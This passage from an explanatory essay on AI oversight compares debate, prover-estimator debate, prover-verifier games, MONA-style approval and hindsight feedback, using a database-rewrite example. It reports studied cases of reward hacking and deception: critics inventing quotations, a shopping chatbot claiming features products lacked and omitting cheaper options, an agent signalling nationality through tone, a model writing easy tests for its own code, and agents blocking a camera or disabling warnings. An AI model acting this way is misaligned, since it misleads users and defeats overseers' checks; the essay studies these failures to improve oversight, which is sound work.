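Christiano noted that one can extend the idea of hints as far as debate, although this leaves open whether debate works. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed in 2018, a second model argues against the first, and the overseer decides which is right. Training rewards each model for winning.

Ideally, the two sides narrow their dispute until they reach something the overseer can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate over a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function gives a wrong result for a certain input. The change's author traces the function through that input, and the critic replies that one step calls a library function that behaves differently. The author cites the library's documentation, and the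 critic answers that the live system runs a different version of the library. The overseer can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

Suppose a critic exposes a flaw in 70% of faulty rewrites but wrongly discredits 10% of sound ones. If an explained rewrite has 12 to 1 odds of being sound before criticism, surviving criticism raises them to 12 × 0.9/0.3 = 36 to 1, or a 97% chance. Even if explanations no longer provide any evidence of soundness, surviving criticism still raises the odds from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1. But the critic also learns from the criticisms that succeed, and if it learns to discredit sound rewrites as easily as faulty ones, surviving its criticism no longer provides evidence of soundness either.

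#### How much debate helps a judge

Many early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge answered questions about a short story that it could see only through the debaters' quotations. Training the debaters to win made the judge more accurate. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this line of work, mentions that an AI judge in an earlier experiment agreed with a lone advocate about 90% of the time. With a better-calibrated judge, debate was the only arrangement in which stronger arguers clearly led to better verdicts.

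The early results are much weaker when the judge can see everything. In other work from 2024, Kenton and a different group of colleagues found no consistent advantage for debate over letting the judge answer alone. This case is more relevant to the rewrite, because the overseer has the code in front of it and still can't tell what the code will do.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with a lone advocate on claims about Covid and the climate. A lone advocate who was right raised the accuracy of the AI judges, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B, more than a debate did, but one who was wrong lowered it sharply. Debate gave steadier results, especially for the weaker judge.

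*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Each person saw two statements about a specialised topic, such as the safety of mirror life, and chose the one they believed, then chose again after reading arguments. When the arguments came from a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A lone advocate made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The advocate defended the true statement in half the sessions and the false one in the rest, much like an agent that justifies harmful actions as readily as sound ones.

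The human result is encouraging, but 57.6% is still poor, since guessing between two statements gives 50% on average. The starting figure was below 50% partly because the experiment included many people who held a false belief about the general topic. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people judged the same question and the team weighted their votes.

AI judges benefited less reliably. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Larger panels of AI judges brought no significant gain. When similar judges discussed a case, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones.

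*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its version of debate, one model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The paper compares this with a judge given only the solver's defence. Debate improved verdicts for three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally, and made no difference for the other two.

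Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of accepting them on trust. Where debate failed, neither condition held, and judges checked far less once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. They also found that one critique provided almost all the benefit and that further rounds added nothing measurable.

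The benefit came mainly from accepting fewer wrong solutions, which is useful to an overseer that wants to avoid approving a faulty rewrite. But a critic can help only if it predicts the consequences better than the overseer does, so debate doesn't help when nobody can predict them. It also doesn't help when a critic has an accurate hunch it can't explain, because a judge that rightly insists on checking claims will have nothing to check.

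#### Training with a critic

Debate is useful here only if it still works when models are trained with it. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* raises the worry that, on questions that are hard to verify, models will become more compelling faster than they become more accurate. Instead of training models, the group selected the best of many proposals and critiques, which takes less compute. According to Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic improved accuracy in that study, but optimising the critic contributed little.

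Kenton and colleagues trained both sides. One model learned to write solutions and also to criticise them, and the judge stayed the same. If the solution won a share *r* of the judge's votes, its author received *r* and the critic received 1 − *r*. The results on new problems were:

| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
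| Reward for correct answers, from an answer key | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but collapsed without one, and a team without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. With the critic, the author no longer impersonated the judge. Reward hacking came sooner with a weaker judge, but letting the author reply to the critic partly made up for this.

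In early runs, the critics won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the team limited critiques to 150 words. This kept the game balanced, but it may leave too little room to explain a subtle flaw. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, but they learned to ignore this instruction because only attacks earned reward. Against the weakened judge, critics invented quotations and claimed that the author had misread the problem. When the team instead rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, the critic learned slowly.

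A research update on another attempt to train debaters describes critics that praised a solution in their first turn and attacked it in their last, when its author could no longer reply. The judge rejected correct solutions more and more often. But the solutions kept improving, presumably because good ones still did better than bad ones against equally harsh critics. So a team that uses debate only in training might tolerate some unfair criticism. But such criticism would be a serious problem if the overseer also relied on the verdict to decide whether to run the rewrite.

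### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An honest critic can lose a recursive debate, in which each round examines one part of the previous claim. A dishonest debater can split a claim into parts so that the critic knows one is false but cannot say which. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared in experiments with people before anyone had a theory of it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with prime numbers. A computer can quickly establish that a very large number is not prime, but may have no practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and asserts that each range contains none. The critic is sure that one of these assertions is false. To win, it has to pick the range that contains a factor, but it can only guess.

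In prover-estimator debate, the prover splits its claim into parts. The critic, called the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. The prover then picks a part, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and defends that answer in the next round. The prover's reward depends on how wrong the estimate was.

Suppose a false claim has ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 10% chance of being false. The part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does this again in the next round, the error is about 0.01. Hiding the flaw therefore gains the prover almost nothing, and the estimator can still judge the original claim false.

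The price is that correct arguments can also lose if they are delicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability

$$\rho\,\varepsilon$$

of being wrong. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, critics would have to overturn a quarter of those to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs 20 claims that must all be true, ρ is 20. An honest prover can count on an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the debate. For *d* = 3 that is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/160,000 for the chain of 20, which is probably too little for training to detect.

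Stability affects only whether good arguments win. Even without it, the estimator can defeat a false argument with limited extra computation. So the protocol is another form of default pessimism, applied to arguments. An agent may be right that its rewrite is safe and still fail to win approval, if the rewrite's safety depends on 20 assumptions about the data all holding. (A July 2026 version of the paper corrects the definition of stability, after an error in the main theorem.)

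The first attempt to train models this way failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to debate questions about long texts. The estimator's calibration did not reliably improve, and in a sample debate its estimates stayed near 50%. The prover barely changed, and often split a claim into parts that had little to do with it. Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory. They argue that the protocol may favour honesty at equilibrium, but that ordinary training doesn't necessarily lead models to that equilibrium. They also say the small models and shallow debates probably contributed. They did not test arguments with hidden flaws.

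### The cost of explanations that can be checked

Prover-verifier games try to directly preserve the gap between the acceptance rates of sound and faulty explanations. A prover learns to write solutions that a weaker verifier accepts. The prover sometimes has to argue for a wrong answer, and the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Ideally, the verifier accepts every correct solution and no argument can make it accept a wrong one. In the database example, the acceptance rates would be 100% for sound explanations and 0% for faulty ones.

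Kirchner and colleagues applied this to school mathematics in 2024 and found a loss of accuracy that they called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained to be checkable solved about 60% of the problems, while one trained only to be correct solved 80%.

Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by giving the two jobs to different models. A solver learns to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites the solution, keeping its answer, so that the verifier can check it. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. Their own version of joint training reached only 22.3%, though they suspect this was partly because the prover had no chance to reason before writing its solution. The translations became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found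 them easier to check.

A translator seems well suited to an agent that finds good actions but explains them badly, though it may produce a tidy argument that has little to do with why the agent chose the action. This is harmless in mathematics, where a valid proof is enough regardless of who thought of it. But an argument for an unfamiliar rewrite is rarely a complete proof, and the agent's real reason might be exactly what would have worried the overseer. The verifier was also trained on problems with known answers. For actions whose consequences can't be predicted, someone has to establish which were sound before a verifier can learn to recognise a misleading explanation.

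### Steps that each make sense

The agent can replace an opaque action with several that need little explanation. Caleb Biddulph, who worked on MONA with Farquhar and colleagues, sketched a way to train for this in a discussion of their blog post. A person sees a problem, part of the agent's reasoning and two possible next steps, and chooses the better one. The person should rank a leap they can't follow below a series of understandable steps to the same conclusion, even if the leap is correct.

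Because the reasoning may be very long, AI debaters would help the person compare the steps. A debater might point out that a step that seems insightful only repeats something from much earlier. A judge model would learn to imitate the person's choices, and its scores would serve as the approval in MONA. Biddulph assumed that people with such help are hard to fool, at least by agents below superhuman level, but acknowledged that this assumption might fail with a more intelligent agent or much longer reasoning.

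The agent might split the rewrite into steps, first changing how the task reads one table, then how it joins two tables, and so on. If ten such steps are each 99% likely to be sound, and their faults are independent, the whole has a 90% chance of being sound, compared with 80% for the unexplained rewrite. With 40 steps, the chance falls to 67%. Splitting therefore helps only if the overseer's doubt about each step shrinks faster than the number of steps grows.

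Steps that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. Suppose one step copies every row that has a customer number into a new table, and a later step deletes the old table. Each step is routine, but together they lose every row without a customer number. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that a sequence of steps is generally harder to evaluate than a single step of the same length, because each step can depend on what happened before. Even under MONA, the overseer has to judge each step in light of the earlier ones.

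Requiring the agent to format its work as steps is not enough. Kenton and colleagues also made the agent write its solutions as numbered steps of limited length, but accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell quickly. They suspect that the formatting took up capacity the model needed for mathematics. Biddulph's raters would judge whether they could follow each step, which nobody did in that experiment.

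Some good actions have no understandable intermediate steps. AlphaGo's Move 37 was the placement of a single stone, so professionals could not have approved it step by step. Similarly, if an agent favours a rewrite because of faint patterns across its training data, it may be unable to break that preference into parts. Biddulph's rule would then train it to choose something else.

### Small tests as steps

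The agent can still propose a test, such as running the rewrite on an isolated copy of yesterday's data and comparing the rows with those from the old version. The overseer can't predict what the rewrite will do, but it can predict that the test will do no damage, that deleting the copy will undo the test, and that a difference in the rows would be informative. Because the test is a familiar action with a clear purpose, even a cautious overseer could approve it.

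Suppose the test catches 70% of faulty rewrites and never fails a sound one. A rewrite that passes has a 93% chance of being sound and an expected value of 0.81. If the agent adds the index whenever the rewrite fails the test, the average result is 0.78, slightly better than with the explanations described earlier. The agent can't change the number of rows with persuasive wording, but it can still choose a test that it expects the rewrite to pass, such as one on a day when every row had a customer number.

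Ordinary training encourages an agent to choose easy tests for its own work, because an easy test makes later approval more likely. The Gemini model learned to write such tests for its own code. Under MONA, the overseer scores the choice of test before the test runs, based on how safe and informative it expects the test to be. The result can affect how the overseer scores the next step, but that score doesn't reward the earlier choice of test, so training gives the agent no incentive to choose an easy one.

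Rohin Shah, another of MONA's developers, suggested in the same discussion that the overseer could see the immediate result of an action, such as the page that opens after a click, before scoring it. He thought this seemed safe and would prevent many simple errors. Tests need more care, because if the overseer scores a test higher when the rewrite passes, the agent again gains from choosing an easy test. The score should therefore depend on what the test could have revealed.

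Tests of this kind require a copy that behaves like the original and effects that appear quickly. Many databases meet both conditions, but a message to a customer or a change in company policy may meet neither. Even a test on a faithful copy of a database will not reveal a problem that first appears when a new row is added next month.

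## What is gained and lost by waiting for the outcome?

In 2020, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo used the example of an agent emailing a customer to argue against training that relies on foresight. The agent cannot test the email on a copy of the customer, and an overseer that scores it before the customer replies has to decide immediately whether it was good. In ordinary training, the overseer can give the email a score of 0, wait for the reply, and then reward or punish the agent. The training algorithm assigns credit to the email based on that later score, so nobody has to forecast the email's effect.

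Ngo thought this mattered most for novel strategies. An overseer that relies on foresight must understand in advance every mechanism it wants the agent to use, so it has to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps much more. An overseer that waits for the outcome only has to recognise a good result. A simple rule could reward AlphaGo for winning, but Ngo guessed that the program would have taken years or decades longer if its overseer had first needed to understand the merit of each move. Speeches are also easier to judge after the audience has reacted, and business ideas after someone has tried them. He accepted that plans lasting decades need some forecasting under any method, because training can't wait that long.

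He also doubted that short-sighted training is safer in itself, since one can convert any set of approval scores into rewards for ordinary training. If *M* is the approval for an action, *s′* is the state that follows and *a′* is an action available there, the reward is

$$R = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

Suppose the overseer scores the email 0.6 and the best follow-up 0.5, and γ is 0.9. The email's reward is 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.15. An agent that plans ahead adds the 0.45 back and values the email at 0.6 again, so both methods favour the same actions. Rohin Shah, who later helped develop MONA, replied that the conversion wastes work, because the overseer has already decided which actions deserve credit and the agent must work that out again.

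### Shah's replies to Ngo

Shah agreed that forecasting is a burden, but somebody has to predict the long-term effects, and he didn't want to leave that to an agent that might not choose what people consider good. He also expected small errors in approval to do less harm than small errors in a reward. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles because this earned points. A person who had to approve each action would not have approved the circling. Shah added that amplification or debate could make the overseer more capable than the agent, even when the agent is more capable than any person.

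Shah responded to the complaint about missing information by suggesting that the overseer could watch the whole run and then approve or disapprove of each action. Ngo called this semi-myopia and objected that it restores the incentive to manipulate. If ten actions together mislead the overseer into thinking that the resulting state is excellent, it will give all ten credit for leading there. Training then reinforces the entire deception, just as it would if the algorithm had carried the credit back to them. Shah accepted that an overseer worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions should score before that many have passed.

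Ngo thought that good foresight might have the same problem. He imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to slip propaganda into it. To score the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If it predicts well enough, it in effect reads the propaganda and may be swayed by it. If its predictions are too vague for that, they may also be too vague to train an agent to build a rocket, where an early action might be making a bolt needed months later. This argument is strongest when early actions depend on late details. Often the overseer can approve a sound design first and judge the bolts once the design shows which ones are needed.

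### The same judge before and after the event

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a judge gains from hindsight. The experiment used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent types commands to complete tasks such as putting a heated mug on a table. The main judge was JEV, a commercial model that chooses among given options and assigns each a probability.

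When JEV chose the actions itself, it completed 42.9% of the tasks. It often put the mug on the table without heating it. In situations like this, it gave only 14.6% of its probability to actions that led towards heating the mug. This rose to 77.6% when the goal was only to heat the mug. JEV could evidently identify the right action, but it favoured the easier part of the task when the goal included both.

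JEV judged such actions better once it could see what followed. For actions that had started a successful run, its average score for whether the action helped rose from 0.41 when it saw only the run so far to 0.59 when it saw the whole run.

The team then used JEV's scores, together with the usual reward for completing the task, to train a small language model:

| Training signal | Tasks completed |
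|---|---|
| Reward for the final result only | 72.8% |
| Also JEV's hindsight answer to "did this action help?" | 82.9% |
| Also JEV's hindsight answer to "will the task succeed?" | 69.3% |

When the overseer can see how a run ended, asking whether the task would succeed gives the same answer for every action in the run, and this made training slightly worse. With this question, JEV scored actions that achieved part of the goal only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing. The gap was 0.36 when it judged whether each action had helped. An overseer that waits for the outcome therefore still has to work out which actions contributed to it.

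This supports Ngo's point that a judge can recognise a useful action it would not have chosen. The experiment doesn't address his worry about manipulation. The simulated household records whether the mug is hot and where it is, so no sequence of actions can make a failed task count as a success.

### Six ways to construct approval

Several designs fall between pure foresight and ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval and list them roughly from safest to least safe. The last column below applies each one to the unknown rewrite of the database task.

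| Source of the approval | How it works | Effect on the unknown rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's own plan | The overseer predicts how it would finish the task, and approves actions that would help it do so | Low score, because the overseer could not build on code it doesn't understand |
| The overseer's forecast | The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next | 0.65, with a large uncertainty |
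| A better forecaster | A research team or prediction market makes the forecast | Near 0.9 or −0.35, if someone reads the code and reports honestly |
| The overseer finishes the task | The overseer continues from the action, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward it gets | 0.9, unless the overseer's work exposes the data loss |
| The agent finishes the task | The agent continues in a simulator, and the overseer scores the consequences | 0.9, unless the simulation reveals the data loss |
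| Full replay | The agent finishes the real task, and the overseer assigns credit as ordinary training would | 0.9, unless someone notices the data loss |

Farquhar and colleagues think relying on the overseer's own plan is probably too restrictive, because judging a plan is easier than producing one and carrying it out. They used the overseer's forecast in their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases. Even with a forecast, the overseer still needs a policy, such as default pessimism or abstention, for actions whose consequences it cannot predict.

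Like escalation, a better forecaster can make the action foreseeable, but the overseer then has to trust the forecaster. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality. They would bet on a high reward without mentioning that the designer would object, and the overseer would approve the hack without knowing it was one. A market that paid out on running time would price the rewrite near 0.9 even if every trader knew that it lost rows.

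When the agent finishes the task in a perfect simulator, its incentives are much like those in ordinary training. One advantage of an imperfect simulator is that the agent gains nothing from exploiting real-world features the simulator leaves out. Full replay is ordinary training and gives up all the protection.

Heath tested part of this range in Camera Dropbox, a small grid world from the MONA paper. The agent should push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera with another box and then score twice. In the original results, ordinary training led to this hack 91.5% of the time, while MONA with exact forecasts never led to it and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the exact forecasts with ones learned from data. The best run had no hacking but produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about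 a million originally, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything cannot hack. He left approval based on simulated outcomes to future work.

### Approval from a frozen model

Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on a simulated outcome in the loan task. They had a frozen model, one that no longer learns, make the decision from the agent's summary of an application. They used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary.

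A decision scored 1 if it matched the data and −1 otherwise. Decisions based on cash flow were right 70% of the time, so they scored 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, while decisions based on nationality could score 1. Any hint of nationality that the frozen model picked up could therefore raise the approval for the summary by as much as 0.6.

This design is less safe than it looks. The agent can't develop a private code with a model that never learns, but it can still learn what sways that model. As in ordinary training, the agent conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. When the team changed only the nationality on an application, the decisions changed. This did not happen when a language model scored the summary directly, without seeing any decision.

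Another comparison helps explain why freezing the model did not prevent the hack. The team gave a frozen model summaries written by an agent in ordinary training, then compared the rewards from its decisions with those from the agent's own. Early in training, the agent's rewards were only slightly higher than the frozen model's, so the summaries already influenced a reader that had learned no private code. The gap widened later because the agent had become better at reading the hints in its own summaries. Freezing the model prevents this later coordination but not the simpler influence.

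The team designed the data so that the hack would be rewarded, so the experiment shows that this failure can happen but not how common it would be. It also shows that the problem can return even when the overseer doesn't wait for the real outcome.

### When hindsight makes an agent more honest

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) warns that judgements made during a conversation can mislead when the consequences come later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy with chatbots that advise shoppers, and found that showing evaluators a simulated outcome improves training.

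Each simulated customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and often wants the cheapest one that has it. The chatbot has the details of three products, but the customer has to ask for them. A larger language model plays the customer, talks to two chatbots, decides what to buy from each, and chooses between the two services. In ordinary feedback, the customer makes this choice straight after the conversation, while in hindsight simulation it first learns whether the purchase has the required feature.

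The team measured the real benefit to the customer separately. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best choice scores 1.

With immediate feedback, one chatbot reached almost perfect ratings while the average benefit fell to −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight, the ratings were lower but the benefit was +0.18. Liang and colleagues then tested another pair of chatbots on 200 people:

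| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked both chatbots about equally at first, so their immediate ratings contained almost no warning that one was misleading them.

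The method works because the simulator doesn't rely on any of the chatbot's claims. A false claim can change what the customer buys, but not the television's resolution. The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. When the chatbot's own, much smaller model simulated the outcomes, the average benefit was still +0.12.

Training with hindsight discouraged false claims but not omissions, because the customer learned only about the product it had bought. In one case the customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and found that the racks did adjust, so nothing in the outcome revealed the omission. By the team's measure, the purchase was worth 770/950, or 0.81, when 1 was possible.

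The shopping and loan results are compatible because different things were wrong. In the shop, the customer's expectations were wrong and the outcome corrected them. In the loan task, the recorded decisions themselves rewarded the use of nationality, so an approval based on them rewarded it too. One can write the two kinds of score as

$$\text{foresight score} = \text{true value} + \text{forecasting error}$$

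$$\text{outcome score} = \text{true value} + \text{measurement error}$$

Training increases whichever error the agent can influence. Waiting for the outcome therefore helps if the agent can distort people's expectations more easily than the measured result, and does harm if the measured result is easier to distort.

Farquhar and colleagues classify the chatbot's behaviour as a single-step hack because it takes only one flattering or false answer. For future systems much more capable than people, they would still use foresight and deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as better tools for checking answers, because they expect people to become less able to tell whether an outcome is really good. Waiting seems the better choice in a shop, where anyone can look up a television's resolution.

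### Hidden damage in the database

The database example lies between these cases because its outcome can be easy or hard to measure. If the overseer scores the rewrite by its running time, sound and faulty versions both earn 0.9, so the average reward is 0.9 although the true mean is 0.65. Waiting then removes the overseer's doubt but doesn't make its score more accurate.

Suppose checks after each run catch a faulty rewrite with probability *d*, in which case it gets its true value of −0.35. The average reward for a faulty rewrite is then 0.9 − 1.25*d*, and the average over all rewrites is 0.9 − 0.25*d*:

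| Chance of catching a fault | Average reward, faulty rewrites | Average reward, all rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 24% | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| 100% | −0.35 | 0.65 |

The reward is right on average only if the checks catch every loss, but imperfect checks can still discourage faulty rewrites. The index is worth 0.60, so a faulty rewrite earns less than the index if the checks catch more than 24% of faults.

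That threshold assumes that every fault is equally likely to be detected. Suppose instead that the checks always catch half of the possible faults and never catch the other half. The overall detection rate is still 50%, but the agent can learn to produce rewrites with the undetectable faults, which earn 0.9 every time. The detection rate measured before training can therefore be far higher than the rate after training.

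An agent that gets credit for later outcomes can also gain by weakening the checks. Suppose an earlier action switches off a warning that would have caught every lost row. The reward for a faulty rewrite then rises from −0.35 to 0.9, and ordinary training credits the extra 1.25, less any discount, to the action that switched off the warning. MONA would remove this incentive.

Finally, if the overseer waits for real outcomes, somebody has to suffer the bad ones. If the agent tries 100 different rewrites on the live database and a fifth of them are faulty, it loses data about 20 times while it learns.

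### Waiting for part of the outcome

The overseer can see some of an action's results before scoring it without waiting for the final outcome. In the mildest version, which Shah proposed, it sees only the immediate result of each action. He also suggested that if each action is only a click, many clicks could be grouped into one step, perhaps a hundred. An overseer can often judge a completed form more easily than a single click. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but safely smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable damage.

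In another version of MONA, the agent learns from the rewards over a horizon of a few steps and from the overseer's approval, which accounts for later consequences. In Camera Dropbox, hacking became more common as the horizon grew. But with noise in the overseer's forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Some intermediate horizons gave good performance without hacking. The safe range was wider when the agent had to move more boxes to block the camera, because the hack then took more steps. In practice, nobody knows in advance how many steps the shortest hack takes, so the designer has to guess cautiously.

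A short wait also favours actions whose benefits arrive before their harms. One night is long enough to see that the rewrite is fast, but perhaps not to hear from the colleague whose monthly report is missing rows. A pushy email may bring an order today and lose the customer next year. For such actions, an overseer that waits briefly and scores what it has seen can do worse than one that forecasts the outcome without waiting, unless it also forecasts the later consequences.

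An overseer can see more of an action's outcome by trying the action in a sandbox, as in the earlier test that compared rows on a copy of the database. Ngo expected almost all training on outcomes to happen in simulation, where runs take few resources.

But if the result of the trial becomes the score, the agent has an incentive to exploit any flaw in the comparison, even when the overseer chooses the data and writes the comparison. This risk is small if the comparison covers nearly everything that matters, as it might for rows in a table. A simulated customer who reads the email is a much weaker check, because the agent can learn which emails get good responses from the simulation.

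### Reasoning from precedent

An overseer that never looks at the outcome of the present action can still learn from the outcomes of earlier actions. Christiano thought overseers need such precedents, even though an earlier action may have only appeared to work.

The numbers show how badly this can go. Before the first night, the odds that the rewrite is sound are 4 to 1. Suppose it then runs for ten nights without complaint, and the overseer believes that a fault would have a 50% chance of showing each night. A faulty rewrite would pass all ten nights only once in 1,024 times, so the overseer now puts the odds at

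$$4 \times 1024 = 4096 \text{ to } 1$$

If the fault cannot show at all, the ten nights provide no evidence and the odds are still 4 to 1. The overseer has become almost certain for no good reason, and will score similar rewrites highly from then on.

Dai pointed out that people run this risk even without AI. Someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks might try several defences, find one that happens to make the detector report no attack, and then use it much more. Training makes the problem worse, because the agent tries far more actions than a person would and so is more likely to find one that makes the detector miss an attack.

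Scoring by precedent weakens the link between an action's outcome and its own reward. Under MONA, the score for tonight's rewrite stays the same whatever happens tomorrow, so the agent gains nothing within the run by disguising the result. But the disguised result can still become a precedent that raises the scores of similar actions later in training. The overseer can limit this by giving weight only to precedents that somebody has checked in a way that could have revealed the fault, such as counting rows instead of waiting for complaints.

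### Outcomes that a program can check

In formal mathematics, an overseer can wait for the outcome with much less risk. If the program that checks the proof is sound, it accepts only valid proofs, however strange the individual steps look.

Suppose an agent introduces an intermediate claim that no mathematician can see the point of, and uses it a hundred lines later to finish the proof. An overseer that relied on foresight would probably have given the claim a low score, as professional Go players might have done with AlphaGo's Move 37. With a proof checker, the overseer can leave the claim unscored, give the complete proof a reward of 1, and let training assign credit to the earlier steps. Nobody has to predict whether the claim will be useful, and the agent doesn't have to persuade anyone that it will be. Unless the checker has a bug, the agent also can't arrange its early steps to get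 a false proof accepted.

People still have to check that the theorem matches what they meant. For the database, the agent could supply a formal proof that the new code returns the same rows as the old code for every table. The overseer would then have to read only that statement, not the rewrite or the proof. But if the statement covers only rows with a customer number, the proof can be valid and the other rows can still disappear. The overseer should write or approve the statement first, because an agent that chooses its own has an incentive to choose one that is easy to prove, just as the Gemini model wrote tests that were easy to pass.

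This approach also needs an exact description of how the database behaves, and a proof about the code doesn't establish that the live system matches that description. People can write such a description for many programs with enough effort, but for the email they would have to define a good effect on the customer precisely enough for a program to verify it, which nobody knows how to do.

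## Does penalising uncertainty turn training into imitation?

When an overseer cannot check an outcome with a program or wait for it, the simplest remaining policy is to deduct points for its own uncertainty. Overseers are usually least uncertain about things they have seen many times, so an agent trained on these scores might learn only to repeat familiar behaviour, which a developer could get more easily through imitation. Whether this happens depends on the size of the penalty, and even more on what the overseer counts as uncertainty.

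### Approval without a penalty

Farquhar and colleagues prove that approval can improve on imitation when there is no penalty. Take an expert who follows a policy π. Let the approval for an action equal the value of the state it leads to, assuming that the expert takes over from there. At each state *s*, the agent then picks the action *a* that maximises

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = r_I(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[v_\pi(s')]$$

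where *s′* is the next state. The expert's own action is one of the candidates, so the agent's choice is worth at least as much. This is true at every later state too, so the agent earns at least as much reward over the whole task as the expert does. Farquhar and colleagues describe imitation as zero steps of improvement on the expert and MONA as one step.

The theorem assumes perfect training and exact values, and Heath's experiment with learned approval met neither condition.

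### What the penalty changes

Suppose the overseer's mean forecasts are exactly right, but it doesn't know this and still deducts *k* standard deviations. Let *e* be the expert's action and *a* the agent's choice. The agent's choice has the highest penalised score, so

$$Q_\pi(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_\pi(s,e) - k\,[\sigma(e) - \sigma(a)]$$

If the overseer is no more uncertain about the expert's action than about the agent's choice, the term in brackets is zero or negative and the guarantee still holds. Otherwise the agent can do worse than the expert. For example, an expert who would run the unknown rewrite expects 0.65, but at *k* = 1 the agent adds the index and gets 0.60. The inequality allows a loss of up to 0.45 here, and such losses can add up over the steps of a task.

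This could easily happen when the overseer is a cheap language model and the expert is a senior engineer, because the engineer's best ideas may be the hardest for the model to predict. When the overseer is itself the expert, it probably knows its own habits well. The agent then departs from those habits only if the forecast gain is at least *k* times the extra uncertainty. At *k* = 1, the agent would choose the rewrite over the index only if the rewrite's forecast were at least 0.45 higher, and it is only 0.05 higher.

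If the forecasts contain errors, the guarantee without a penalty also fails, because the agent may choose an action that the overseer overrates. The bound from Jin and colleagues then gives some protection, because its proof works for any action, not only the best one. If the penalty is at least as large as every error, the agent's choice is worse than the expert's by at most twice the penalty on the expert's action.

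### A very large penalty

As *k* grows, the means matter less and the agent picks the action the overseer is most certain about. This resembles imitation, but the agent doesn't copy how often demonstrators chose each action.

Suppose engineers added an index on 100 nights, and on 50 other nights refreshed the statistics that the database uses to plan its work. If the uncertainty about an action is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of comparable cases, it is 0.05 for the index, as before, and 0.07 for the refresh. Suppose also that the refresh has a mean of 0.63, compared with 0.60 for the index. An imitator would add an index two thirds of the time. An agent that maximises the penalised score always refreshes the statistics if *k* is below about 1.45 and always adds the index if *k* is between 1.45 and 12. Above 12, both actions score below zero, so the agent does nothing, which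 carries no penalty because the overseer is certain of its value.

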